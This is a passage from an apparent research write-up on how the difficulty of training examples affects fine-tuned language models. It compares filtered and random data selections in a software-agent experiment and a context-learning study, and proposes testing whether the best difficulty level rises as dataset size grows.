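A curve can flatten because the new examples are too easy. In the software experiment, the researchers had the teacher models attempt each issue 3 to 12 times and kept only the issues that the teachers solved on some attempts but not others. The model trained on this selection solved 57.8% of the test problems, compared with 54.2% for one trained on a random selection of all the successful trajectories. Issues that the teachers never solved have no successful trajectories, so neither selection included them, and the filter could improve on the random selection only by removing issues that the teachers always solved.

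The 3.6-point gap is not much more than one standard error, but the context-learning study found a similar benefit. With 3,000 examples in each case, the model scored 19.17 when all the questions had passed a check that they required the document, and 17.75 when the set also included questions that had failed it.

Neither experiment varied difficulty and dataset size together, but the best difficulty may well rise as the dataset grows. A model that has seen a hundred trajectories still has to learn how to use its tools and when to stop, and easy problems show both clearly. After ten thousand trajectories, another easy solution mostly repeats what the model can already do, while a harder one may contain a step it hasn't learned. If so, a dataset with a fixed mix of difficulty would plateau earlier than one that became harder as it grew.

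An experimenter could test this by training on easy, medium and hard problems at several dataset sizes and checking whether the best difficulty level changes with size. The result probably wouldn't apply to factual recall, where training on the hardest examples did the most damage.
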